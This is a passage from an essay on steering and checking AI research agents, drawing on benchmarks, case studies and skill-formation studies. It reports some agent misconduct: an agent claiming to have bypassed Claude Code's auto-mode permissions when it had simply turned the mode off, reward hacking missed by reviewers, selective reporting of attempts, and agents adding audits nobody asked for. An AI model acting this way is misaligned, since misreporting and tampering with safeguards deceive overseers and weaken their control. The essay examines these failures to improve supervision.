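Suppose 30% of reports are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of those and rejects 10% of the correct ones will reject 22% of all reports, and 19% of the reports they approve will be wrong. If a second reviewer rejects reports at the same rate but at random, 30% of the reports they approve will be wrong, as with no review. If the first reviewer learned to catch 90% of the wrong reports while still rejecting 10% of the correct ones, about 5% of the reports they approve would be wrong.

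To estimate c, someone has to know which reports were wrong. One way is to plant known errors in reports, which can also serve as training. For claims that agents have accepted, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends that experts check a random sample, publish the error rate and repeat the audit whenever the models change. A mentor could audit a junior researcher's approvals in the same way, but a small audit would only rule out very poor checking. If a mentor re-examined 30 approved results and found no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence.

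Adding reviewers helps most when they miss different errors. If three reviewers each independently miss 30% of errors, all three will miss a given error only 2.7% of the time. If they tend to miss the same errors, the figure could stay close to 30%. Copies of one model probably miss many of the same errors, so asking a third copy to review a report may add less than asking a colleague to read twenty of the dialogues before seeing the agent's summary.

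## Steering: when to redirect or stop a run

Checking begins when an agent reports a result. Steering happens earlier, when a training run is half finished or the agent has just proposed its next five experiments. The researcher has only partial evidence, and waiting for more uses up computing time. In the sycophancy experiment, the choices might look like this:

| Decision | Evidence that might justify it |
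|---|---|
| Continue | The caving rate is falling about as fast as the researcher predicted |
| Repeat | A single seed shows a 6-point improvement, and the run-to-run spread is 4 points |
| Change one thing | The model keeps to correct answers but also rejects valid corrections, so the next version adds dialogues in which the user is right |
| Abandon | Three versions have done no better than the control |
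| Ask for an explanation | The caving rate dropped to 2% overnight |

Abandoning an experiment is hard partly because of the time it has already taken, which should not affect the decision. If finishing takes r more hours and has a probability p of producing a result worth V, the researcher can compare

p × V / r

with the same figure for the best alternative. Suppose a training run has used 12 hours and needs 4 more, and the researcher now gives it a 10% chance of success. A new idea needs 8 hours and has a 35% chance of an equally valuable result. Finishing offers 2.5 percentage points of success per hour and the new idea offers 4.4, so the researcher should stop. If the run needed only 2 more hours, it would offer 5 points per hour and be worth finishing.

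### Twenty-four experts and a coding agent

TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) comes closest to a test of steering with a human baseline, because its 24 experts could work only by directing a coding agent. In each run, a Researcher, either a person or the model under test, describes an experiment in ordinary prose. A Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the numbers without interpreting them.

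The Researcher never sees the code. While an experiment runs, the Researcher can cancel it, watch the training curves, or ask questions of the Liaison, another model that reads the Coder's transcript. A monitor rejects descriptions that are too vague to carry out without guessing.

The eight tasks come from AI development and include choosing training data, fine-tuning, and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret, but they published another task that they did not use. In it, the Researcher must choose the best 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text to train a small model in nine languages. Each run gets 40 hours on one H100, with only one experiment at a time. The Researcher sees a validation score for each submission, but a hidden test score decides the result.

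The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field. At least two people attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the compute the expert baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needs to reach it. If the expert finishes a 40-hour run with a score that the model reached after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the comparison uses the model's final score instead.

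Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15–4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run, including salary. But its advantage was mostly speed. At the end of the 40 hours, its improvement over a naive solution was only 1.14 times the experts' improvement.

The compute multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has since doubled about every 3 months (95% interval 1.7–5.0 months). But their final results relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration.

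### What the strongest human runs did

In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the people with the strongest runs used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between repeats. They later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed.

The threshold makes useless changes less likely to look like improvements. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4√2, or 5.7 points. Without a threshold, half of all useless changes will look like improvements. Requiring a gain of more than 4 points reduces this to 24%, and requiring more than 8 reduces it to 8%. Measuring the spread may take three or four extra runs at the start, but the researcher can use that measurement in every later decision.

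The human experts also usually made one change per experiment, whereas Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one. It rarely abandoned an idea midway, and mostly cancelled experiments because of bugs. The averages per run show the difference:

| Researcher | Experiments proposed | Cancelled while running |
|---|---|---|
| Best human on each task | 48.8 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23.6 | 1.6 |
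| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.3 | 0.1 |

The human experts also asked for explanations more often than the models did. All 24 experts questioned the Liaison, with a median of 28 questions per run. Only 69% of model runs included any questions, and the median among those was 4.

How much these habits helped is less clear, because three of the leading models lacked them and still had higher multipliers than the experts. Some indirect evidence comes from a version of Claude Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking while its experiments ran. It often predicted results numerically and listed conditions for stopping an experiment, and it cancelled 3.4 experiments per run, compared with 1.3 for the ordinary version. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but the 95% interval (0.86–2.18) is consistent with no improvement. It also searched the literature more widely,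 so any gain may not have come from the stopping rules.

Even experts took time to learn how to instruct the Coder. The monitor rejected 5.6 experiments per run in the best human attempts, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. About three-quarters of the rejections of human proposals were for vague descriptions. Across all human runs, the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten.

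### When the score is hidden

TasteVal's Researchers could see after every submission whether they were making progress. To find out how much this helped, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the metric and the validation data in versions of four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the metric, so the lower figures probably understate how well the models would compare with people under the same conditions.

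Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly.

Even these versions are tidier than most research, because someone else has chosen the problem and one processor is enough to work on it. The tasks also seem to reward refinement more than invention. Jaffe and Sherburn found no structural component new to the literature in a sample of 540 final submissions by models, or in the human submissions.

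### Short messages during long runs

*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) classifies every message that a researcher sent to a group of agents over 34 days. The agents were in a competition to predict how human cells respond when individual genes are suppressed. They could submit only two entries a day for official scoring, so they relied on a local imitation of the official test. Their score rose from 0.104 to 0.234, which placed them in the top 8.4% of 1,458 teams.

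The researcher typed 302 messages, of which 178 steered the work, and the median length of those 178 was ten words. In the most valuable one, the researcher pointed out that one of the six components of the official score was always zero. That component gave no credit until the error fell below a threshold, so it did not show whether the agents were getting closer. After this message, the agents began tracking the raw error, and the score rose by 0.045, about a third of the total gain.

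One of the researcher's technical suggestions, to use generative models, contributed to every later entry, but another passed the local tests and then lowered the official score.

The agents kept following rules that the system could check, such as not submitting anything without a request, after being told once, but they needed repeated reminders of instructions that required judgment about effort. The researcher asked them 14 times to use idle processors, including four times after the system had a tool for this, and about 13 times to keep exploring after a success.

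Human control also caused delays. Early in the project, each submission needed the researcher's approval, and the agents held back entries until one looked clearly better. They got only one official result in a week. Later the researcher told them to use both submissions allowed each day, and improvements came almost daily. But a major software update arrived the same day as that instruction, so Wang and colleagues cannot separate the two effects, and they had no comparison run without steering.

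Vague encouragement sometimes works. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes an interpretability project in which an agent spent 25.5 hours trying to improve a method for predicting a model's decisions. After 21 experiments with small adjustments had made no progress, the researchers told it to "try more radical approaches", and it devised a new technique that beat the best existing method. About seven hours later they again encouraged "ground-breaking ideas", but the agent spent 4.5 hours on ideas that all made the results worse.

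The agent also found on its own that the same code could score 83.5% in one quick test and 77.3% in another, so it switched to a larger test. A researcher watching for this kind of noise may find that the agent has already dealt with it.

Examples can influence an agent more than the researcher intends. When progress plateaued in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a person changed the agent's written brief to favour bolder ideas and later added five example directions. The agent adapted all five. Such a list may narrow a search without improving it, since runs seeded with human ideas did no better in the August study. Changing the brief may still be wise, because Arcadia's agents ignored later messages that conflicted with their original instructions.

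Agents can also get distracted by procedure. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026) describes projects on chip-design software in which agents kept adding audits and documentation. In one project, four of 16 selected interventions cut back this extra work. In another, the researchers had to reject restrictions that made a theorem easy to prove but meant it no longer addressed the original problem.

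Others worry more about agents giving up too soon. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) instructs a supervising agent to keep the other agents on an approved direction for at least 60 of the system's time steps. So a fixed rule such as "stop after three failures" will suit some agents and make others worse. A junior researcher might first look at what the agent usually does after a failure.

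### Destinations and directions

*Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a research agenda from June 2026, distinguishes research towards a known destination from research in a direction. A researcher who wants to get the caving rate below 20% has a destination, but has only a direction when asking why the model caves more often late in long conversations.

The researcher can measure progress toward a destination and mostly needs to judge the result. When a task has only a direction, a promising route may look worse before it looks better, and there is no obvious stopping point. The researcher must also compare several lines of work and decide which deserve more effort. TasteVal's tasks all have destinations, so its results provide little evidence about this kind of choice.

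Errors also spread more easily when experiments build on one another. The agenda gives a first-hand example from an attempt to find ways around Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent act without asking permission each time. The agent reported success, and the researcher asked it to refine the attack. A few messages later, the researcher became suspicious and found that the agent had simply turned auto mode off.

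In the sycophancy project, a similar mistake might spread like this (the results are invented):

- **1.** Training on firm dialogues lowers the caving rate from 38% to 25%.
  - **1.1.** The bluntest dialogues work best.
    - **1.1.1.** Adding more blunt dialogues lowers the rate further.
    - **1.1.2.** Shorter blunt dialogues work just as well.
  - **1.2.** The method also works on a larger model.
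    - **1.2.1.** The effect lasts through long conversations.
    - **1.2.2.** A pattern inside the model seems to control its firmness.

Suppose the scoring script counts every apology as caving, and the training has only taught the model to stop apologising. All seven results are then misleading, but they appear to confirm one another because every experiment uses the same script. Someone who finds a problem in experiment 1.2.2 would probably suspect the interpretability method first, and might take a long time to trace the fault back to experiment 1. Reading 20 dialogues after experiment 1 could have exposed the fault before the other six experiments ran.

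The early results therefore deserve the most checking. Suppose each experiment has a 10% chance of its own error, and any error spoils the experiments below it. The chance that a result is sound is 90% for experiment 1, 81% (0.9²) on the next level, and 73% (0.9³) on the last. On average, 1.6 of the seven results would be wrong. Checking experiment 1 perfectly and correcting any error would reduce that number by 0.60. Doing the same for experiment 1.1 instead would reduce it by 0.25, and for experiment 1.1.1 by 0.08. Checking the first result therefore prevents more than seven times as many wrong results as checking one of the last.

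Agents may push to build on early results before anyone has checked them. A commenter on the agenda who uses agents for interpretability says the agents try to scale up too early and generalize from single findings. The commenter reduced both problems by having agents report only their data, much as TasteVal's Coder does. The agenda's author also admits to often accepting one of the agent's suggested next steps. Writing down a next step before reading the agent's suggestions would make this habit easier to notice.

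### Several agents and one person

Some systems limit interruptions by saving decisions for natural breaks. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a scientist picks the next hypothesis between rounds and leaves the agent alone during them. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) offers seven levels of human involvement, from none to approving every stage, and argues that human judgment is most useful at a few important decisions.

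The system in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) lets an agent decide when to pause. The agent pauses when the user's intention is unclear, when the next steps are incompatible, when the hypothesis looks settled, or when more work would add little. This helps only if the agent recognises these situations, and it may not pause if it hasn't noticed a bug in its scoring script.

When several agents ask for help at once, the researcher can order their questions by Smith's rule, a result from scheduling theory that ranks jobs by importance divided by the time they take. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) applies the rule to the simplest case, in which only the person can answer and all answers take equally long, so the most important question comes first.

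Suppose agent A has eight idle processors and a question that takes 10 minutes to answer, B has one idle processor and a 5-minute question, and C has two and a 20-minute question. Dividing idle processors by minutes gives priorities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Answering in the order A, B, C results in 165 processor-minutes of idle time, compared with 345 in the reverse order.

The rule only covers agents that are waiting, but a running agent can also waste processor time. An agent that resubmits the same work all night looks busy and asks no questions, so the researcher also needs to check regularly on agents that haven't asked for help.

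People who run several agents already miss some of the agents' requests. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers, most of whom typically ran three coding sessions at once. Participants stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took unexpectedly long. They were most likely to miss the questions and errors, and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

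Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that shows which agents need attention and tested it with 16 people. Participants completed coding tasks 63% faster and supervised one more agent at their busiest, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The dashboard helped them find the agents that needed attention, but they still had to understand the work well enough to correct it. The tasks were short, so longer research runs may be even harder to correct.

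A researcher can't read everything when an AI system produces enough output. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) mapped 103 papers from an automated research system by topic, novelty and review score. About three-quarters had middling scores, and Pal and Mueller suggest concentrating human review on borderline papers. But those scores came from an automatic reviewer, and the one that Zhang and colleagues examined could barely tell accepted papers from rejected ones. Also reading some papers chosen at random would protect against a bad ranking.

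### Will better models need steering?

Another commenter under the agenda doubts that this guidance is worth studying. Tools built around the faults of current models soon become obsolete, and agents with good taste that faithfully pursued the researcher's aims would not need special supervision. An agent that departs from the original goal can also be doing good research, if it has found something more important.

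The agenda replies that it aims to find lasting principles rather than build particular tools, and that even an agent that reasons well can reach a wrong conclusion. It accepts that the case for guidance is weaker if agents become as capable and aligned as people, but doubts that this will happen soon or that anyone could currently tell if it had.

TasteVal gives the objection some support. Even with the metric withheld, Opus 5.0's multiplier was more than nine times that of Opus 4.5, so newer models are also better at working without a score. Habits such as repeating experiments with new seeds seem easy for future models to learn. The month-long cell project is weaker evidence against the objection. The researcher needed more steering messages per unit of progress at the end than at the start, but the project mostly used the same models throughout.

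Researchers will probably stop needing to remind agents to use idle processors before they stop needing to decide what the research is for. A capable agent might correctly report that another week of work would reduce the caving rate by 2 points, but the researcher would still have to decide whether that matters more than studying deception. Even if the model becomes more capable, researchers investigating whether it can be trusted can't simply rely on it to decide when the investigation is complete.

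## Is directing agents a different skill from research taste?

Directing agents involves many decisions researchers have always had to make, such as which comparison would answer a question and when to drop an idea. It also involves work someone running experiments alone never had to do, such as checking whether an agent made 30 attempts and reported only one. People take three positions on which part matters more.

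### Three positions

On the one-skill view, directing agents is research taste applied through a new tool. This assumes that the hard decisions are the same whether a person or an agent writes the code, and that the new parts, such as writing instructions, are easy to learn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes close to this view, concluding that success in steering Claude depends more on domain knowledge than on the ability to write code. However, it studied coding sessions, and domain knowledge is only one part of taste. The view also depends partly on how taste is defined, since much of steering already counts as taste under a definition as broad as the one in Nanda's *My research process*.

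On the management view, directing agents is a separate skill from research taste, closer to running a team and auditing its work. This assumes that explaining tasks, giving feedback and evaluating other people's work are general abilities that carry over to agents. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, argues in One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* that working with agents takes "management 101 skills". He had just taught a four-day class in which executive MBA students, few of whom had ever coded, built startup prototypes with agents. He estimates they got about ten times as far as earlier students had in a semester. Osmani (2026), in *Your AI coding agents need a manager*, argues that a strong technical lead's skills carry over directly to coding with AI.

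Mollick's students included doctors and managers, and he credits their success with agents to years of scoping problems and recognising bad work in their own fields. He also thinks subject expertise improves every part of delegation. His class suggests that people can direct agents without knowing how to program, but it offers little evidence on whether they can do so without knowing the subject.

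On the taste-plus view, a researcher needs taste and some knowledge of how agents fail. This assumes that agents make mistakes competent colleagues rarely make, but that these mistakes are regular enough to learn. Goodfire comes closest to holding this view. The company thinks researchers learn from experience when to distrust a result that looks too good, and it lists the typical ways its agents go wrong. An interpretability researcher commenting on *Human-Guided Agentic Research* reports that agents also keep reverting to the field's standard techniques. Roughly a quarter of the time, the commenter has to send them back to the project's documentation.

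### What supervision consists of

Knowing how people supervise agents helps in judging between these views. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects with their usual agents for about 40 minutes. The developers then drew diagrams of how they supervise. The researchers used these to revise an older model of how people oversee autopilots and industrial robots, and the revised model has seven stages. The study did not cover research, so the last column of this table is a judgment about how each stage would apply to it.

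| Stage | What the supervisor does | Does research taste cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits and success criteria | Mostly. Spelling out limits that a colleague would take for granted is new. |
| Monitor | Watches the agent's reasoning and early outputs | Partly. Taste helps with reading a training curve, but less with noticing that the agent has changed the success criteria. |
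| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | No. This means judging how long the agent can safely work alone. |
| Review | Compares the finished work with what was wanted | Partly. Interpreting the result is taste, but confirming that the agent did what it reported is auditing. |
| Teach | Corrects the agent with further instructions | Slightly. Mentoring is closer. |
| Manual fix | Takes over and makes the change by hand | No. This is what Olah calls technique. |
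| Update assets | Records lessons in instruction files, tests or automatic checks | No, though taste helps decide what is worth recording. |

Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit threads about coding agents and marked 1,114 passages about supervision in a random 30 of them. About half of the passages concerned planning or review, where taste probably contributes most, and another fifth concerned updating assets. These counts measure what developers discuss, which may differ from how they spend their time. The researchers did not test which practices lead to better work.

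Updating assets can turn a single judgment of taste into a permanent check. One developer kept a file of every mistake the agent made, and another wrote a program to catch problems that kept coming up in review. An alignment researcher who has caught three missing controls could write a script that rejects any report that lacks a control. In the older model, the supervisor's last stage was to learn from experience. People who direct agents record some of those lessons in files instead. That is efficient for someone who already understands the lesson, but a junior researcher who has an agent record it may not remember it.

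### What would separate the skills

The best evidence for two skills would be finding some people who have taste but direct agents badly, and others who direct agents well but lack taste. The three views also make different predictions:

| Observation | One-skill view | Management view | Taste-plus view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced researcher's first month with agents | Good from the start | Poor, unless they have managed people | Good designs, but misses faults peculiar to agents |
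| Newcomer after a year of directing agents | Taste has improved too | Directs well but chooses problems no better | Catches familiar faults but misses flawed designs |
| Effect of a list of known agent failures | Small for everyone | Small, because the main need is practice at managing | Largest for experienced researchers |

A fellowship could run another test by having half its fellows practise judging proposals for a month while the other half practise auditing agents' reports, then testing everyone on both. If each group improved only at what it had practised, the skills would look separate. But it would take about 64 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and most cohorts are probably too small for that.

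TasteVal can't separate skill at directing agents from research taste in people, because Jaffe and Sherburn gave all the coding to a fixed agent and the experts could show their taste only by instructing it. The nearest existing evidence comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot. A statistical model that gave each person separate abilities for working alone and working with AI predicted unseen answers better than a model with a single ability.

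The two abilities had a correlation ρ of 0.64 among the people whose solo ability was measured best. The share of variation in one ability that the other does not predict is

1 − ρ²

or about 59%. The 95% interval for ρ reached 0.79, which would still leave 38% unexplained. People who were better at inferring what the chatbot knew did better with it, but no better alone.

This supports the idea that working with AI is partly a separate skill, but participants answered only about three questions each on their own, and even the best-measured group answered six. The chatbots were also old, and solving exam questions is quite different from exercising research taste.

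Riedl and Weidmann also examined a second dataset of 1,621 people, some of whom received AI advice with explanations but could not discuss it. An agent's overnight report is more like this advice than like a conversation. On every question where the AI was wrong, people who received its advice did worse than people working alone. Those who received advice also differed widely in how readily they deferred to the AI.

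A researcher who accepts every report from an agent will be right as often as the agent is, whether that is 95% of the time or 70%. A good record with one reliable agent is therefore little evidence of the researcher's ability to check reports.

Another experiment supports the management view more directly. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had 249 people lead both human teams and teams of AI agents. Each team member held some of the clues to a puzzle, and the leader had to elicit the clues and decide on an answer. After correction for measurement noise, leaders' success with agents correlated at 0.81 with their success with people. The correlation was 0.69 after the researchers also controlled for intelligence, typing speed and skill at such puzzles. Good leaders asked more questions but did not write more words overall.

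Leading agents therefore seems to have much in common with leading people, at least when the task is to gather information. But the strongest predictor of a leader's total contribution was how well they solved the same kind of puzzle alone. The agents shared clues rather than running experiments or writing up results, so the leaders had little to audit.

### A senior researcher and a fluent junior

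A researcher who has led alignment projects for ten years but never used an agent might ask one to run the sycophancy experiment. On reading the report, they would immediately ask for the control and more seeds, and they would suspect that the model had learned never to back down. But they might also assume that the agent had reported every variant it tried, as a careful colleague would. A clear and detailed methods section is much weaker evidence of careful work when it comes from an agent than when it comes from a person, because agents can write one equally well after cutting corners.

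Some evidence suggests that experience doesn't prevent such mistakes. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* reports that safety researchers miss some reward hacking even when they manage only a handful of agents. This fits the taste-plus view. Someone could write down much of what the senior researcher is missing, as Zimmer and colleagues did in their ten rules for agents.

A junior researcher who has directed agents every day for a year but has never finished a project might write clear specifications, compare reports with logs and recognise lottery-farming at once. They might run the same experiment with twelve seeds and correctly conclude that the caving rate fell by 5 points. They might then spend two months improving the method without asking whether anyone needs a 5-point reduction or whether a simple instruction to the model would do as well. Having never had to defend a claim to reviewers,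 they also wouldn't know which objections they need to answer.

If such people exist, part of directing agents is separable from taste. A junior researcher could learn to audit reports without learning to choose problems, because they can see from a log within minutes whether an agent skipped a test, but may not find out for months that they chose a poor problem. The management view would then be right about auditing, and the one-skill view about choosing problems and designing experiments.

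A mentor may find it hard to see what the junior lacks. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game. Some had an agent that edited their code, and the others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The students with the agent produced more accurate code but understood it much less.

In the chatbot group, students who scored higher on an initial web programming quiz also wrote more accurate code. In the agent group, quiz scores did not predict accuracy, because nearly everyone did well, but they still predicted how well students understood their code. Someone who saw only the finished games could not have told which agent users knew web programming. The study used a fairly old model and a small programming task, but a mentor who sees only a fellow's polished report may have the same problem.

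### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's study is much larger, though it doesn't settle which view is right. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

A Claude model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. It considered how precise the user's directions were, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. The rating depended on the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if they knew exactly which accounting rules a script had to follow.

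Models also judged whether each session had succeeded. The strictest measure, verified success, required firm evidence such as passing tests or saved code changes. Anthropic compared sessions involving similar kinds of work:

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

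When a session ran into trouble, 4% of novices and 15% of experts still reached verified success. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Each instruction from an expert led Claude to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice.

Occupation made less difference. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, but this may not support the management view. The measure included users' own confirmation as evidence of success, and Anthropic notes that managers may be more likely to say when they have got what they asked for.

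The expertise rating cannot distinguish between the three views, because it combines skills that would have to be measured separately. Giving precise directions is part of delegating, and asking for verification is part of checking. A researcher with excellent taste who gave vague instructions might get a low rating, and a good manager with modest knowledge of the subject might get a high one. Both ratings also came from the same transcript, so a session that happened to go smoothly could have made its user look more expert.

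Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. These adjustments make it less likely that experts chose easier tasks, but they do not account for differences between individuals. Comparing the same person's sessions on familiar and unfamiliar subjects would help, because the person's general ability to manage agents would stay roughly the same.

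As the vendor, Anthropic has access to far more sessions than an outside researcher could collect, but it benefits commercially from the finding that people in any occupation can use its product. It acknowledges that it could not see whether anyone later used the code. The study also excludes sessions that ran without a user present, which most resemble an overnight research run.

### What employers expect

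In interviews in the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research asked 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety about this more directly. According to its report, senior engineers use agents far more effectively than junior ones, because they recognise badly designed code and give corrective feedback. Juniors often accept the output uncritically and build tangled code that someone later has to rewrite.

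MATS describes its findings as impressions from interviews, and this finding concerns engineering rather than research. Senior engineers usually have better judgment, more programming experience and more practice at managing people, so any of the three views could explain why they do better. The interviews still cast doubt on the idea that juniors will make up for their inexperience by being more comfortable with new tools.

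Interviewees also said that three-month fellowships are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who work well only under close supervision. Agents could make this harder, since they can do some of the planning and correction that supervisors used to do. The organisations expect that within two to five years they will need fewer juniors for technical execution and more people who have research taste and can orchestrate AI systems. A commenter asked how well MATS's 2024 report on the same subject had held up, and was told that nobody had specifically checked.

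Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, explains why the value of senior judgment might rise. David Africa divides alignment research into four categories:

- carrying out a specified experiment;
- open-ended technical work within a field;
- turning a vague concern into a precise question;
- deciding which directions matter.

In March 2026 he expected AI to take over nearly all of the first category within 6 to 12 months, but not to replace human judgment in the last two within 18 months. He argues that as experiments get cheaper, organisations should stop funding people mainly to run them and invest in researchers with good taste. He acknowledges that little quantitative evidence exists on how well AI can turn vague concerns into precise questions.

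A simple model shows the logic. Suppose the value of a year's research is

n × v × s

where n is the number of finished projects, v is the average value of a sound result, and s is the share of results that are sound. With n = 4 and s = 0.5, better taste that raises v from 2 to 3 adds 2 units of value. If agents increase n to 20, the same improvement adds 10.

But better checking adds just as much value. With v = 2, raising s from 0.5 to 0.75 also adds 2 units when n is 4 and 10 when n is 20. Being able to run more experiments therefore makes both taste and checking more valuable, whether or not they are the same skill. Africa's hiring advice is consistent with this, since he suggests hiring "Claude-whisperers" and possibly people with management experience as well as researchers with good taste.

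## Does checking agents require having done the work by hand?

Junior researchers used to learn how experiments go wrong by running them. If agents run the experiments, the people who check the results may never get that experience. Addy Osmani makes this argument about software in *Earning taste and judgment* (2026): "Taste used to be a byproduct of the reps. Agents took the reps." In 2025, some of Anthropic's staff had a similar worry about their own coding skills.

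Applied to alignment research, the argument runs as follows:

1. Checking an agent's work draws on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that a person can use but cannot fully put into words.
2. People acquire this knowledge through hands-on experience, by writing and running experiments and fixing their own errors.
3. Agents now do that work.
4. Therefore, new researchers will check badly.

The conclusion follows only if hands-on experience is the only good way to acquire the knowledge. If people could pick it up by reading logs or questioning an agent, it wouldn't matter much who wrote the code.

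### What experienced checkers know

Suppose an agent reports that ten minutes of fine-tuning cut the caving rate from 40% to 2%. A researcher who has trained dozens of models would probably distrust the result before they could explain why. Perhaps the last time they saw such a sudden improvement, the scoring script was reading an empty file. A newcomer may know that bugs can produce impressive results and still not suspect one here.

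Osmani repeats an example from Scott Hanselman of Microsoft about race conditions, which are bugs where a program's behaviour depends on which of two operations finishes first. An agent may hide such a bug by adding a short pause to the program. A senior developer sees that the bug is still there, while a junior may accept the fix, and the site later crashes. It is easy to learn that a pause doesn't fix a race condition, but harder to notice when that rule applies.

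In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote that people who supervise automated industrial plants need both long-term knowledge of how the process behaves and a sense of what it is doing at the moment. That sense of the current state takes time to build up, and operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. A researcher who opens an agent's report in the morning lacks it, even if they have trained many models.

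One objection is that a newcomer can do much of what a good checker does by following a written list. Running a scoring script on a dummy model, counting the agent's attempts and repeating a result with new seeds all take little intuition.

Agents can do routine checks too. Bainbridge pointed out that if people can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster and take more into account, so a person cannot check each step in real time and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. As agents take over the routine checks, the checking left to people may therefore depend more on tacit knowledge, though nobody has measured how much of that checking does.

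### Whether people learn by fixing their own errors

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report the most direct experiment on how people acquire this knowledge. They gave 52 software developers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the developers had used it before. Half had an AI assistant in a chat window, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

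Developers without AI averaged 67% on the quiz and those with it averaged 50%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Shen and Tamkin report a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points on the 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect size was 0.74 standard deviations. If scores followed a normal curve, a random developer without AI would outscore a random one with it about 70% of the time. With only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

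The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which fits the argument. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Fixing some of these errors required understanding the library, for example when a developer had started an operation without telling the program to wait for it. Shen and Tamkin think people learned to debug by resolving such errors themselves, but they did not test this separately.

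They also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
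| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or verify their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows, half of the AI users, averaged 69%. That is about the same as the developers without AI, so they seem to have learned as much. The two with the highest scores had not written the code themselves, which counts against the claim that people must struggle with their own errors. The people in the last row, who learned least and took longest, worked in a similar way to a junior researcher who hands every crash to an agent.

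These comparisons are weak evidence of cause and effect. The groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so better learners may have asked better questions.

The main result has limits too. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old chat model that did not edit files or run experiments. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because agents let people finish a task with even less thought. The developers took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it is weak evidence of what they would remember a month later. They also earned a flat fee and had no professional reason to learn the library.

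In the web-game experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students with an agent understood their code less well than students with a chatbot. In a second task, all the students had to extend their own game, for instance by adding a reset button, with only the chatbot to help.

Once the agent was taken away, the group that had used it did not do significantly better or worse on this task. They started from better code but understood it less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

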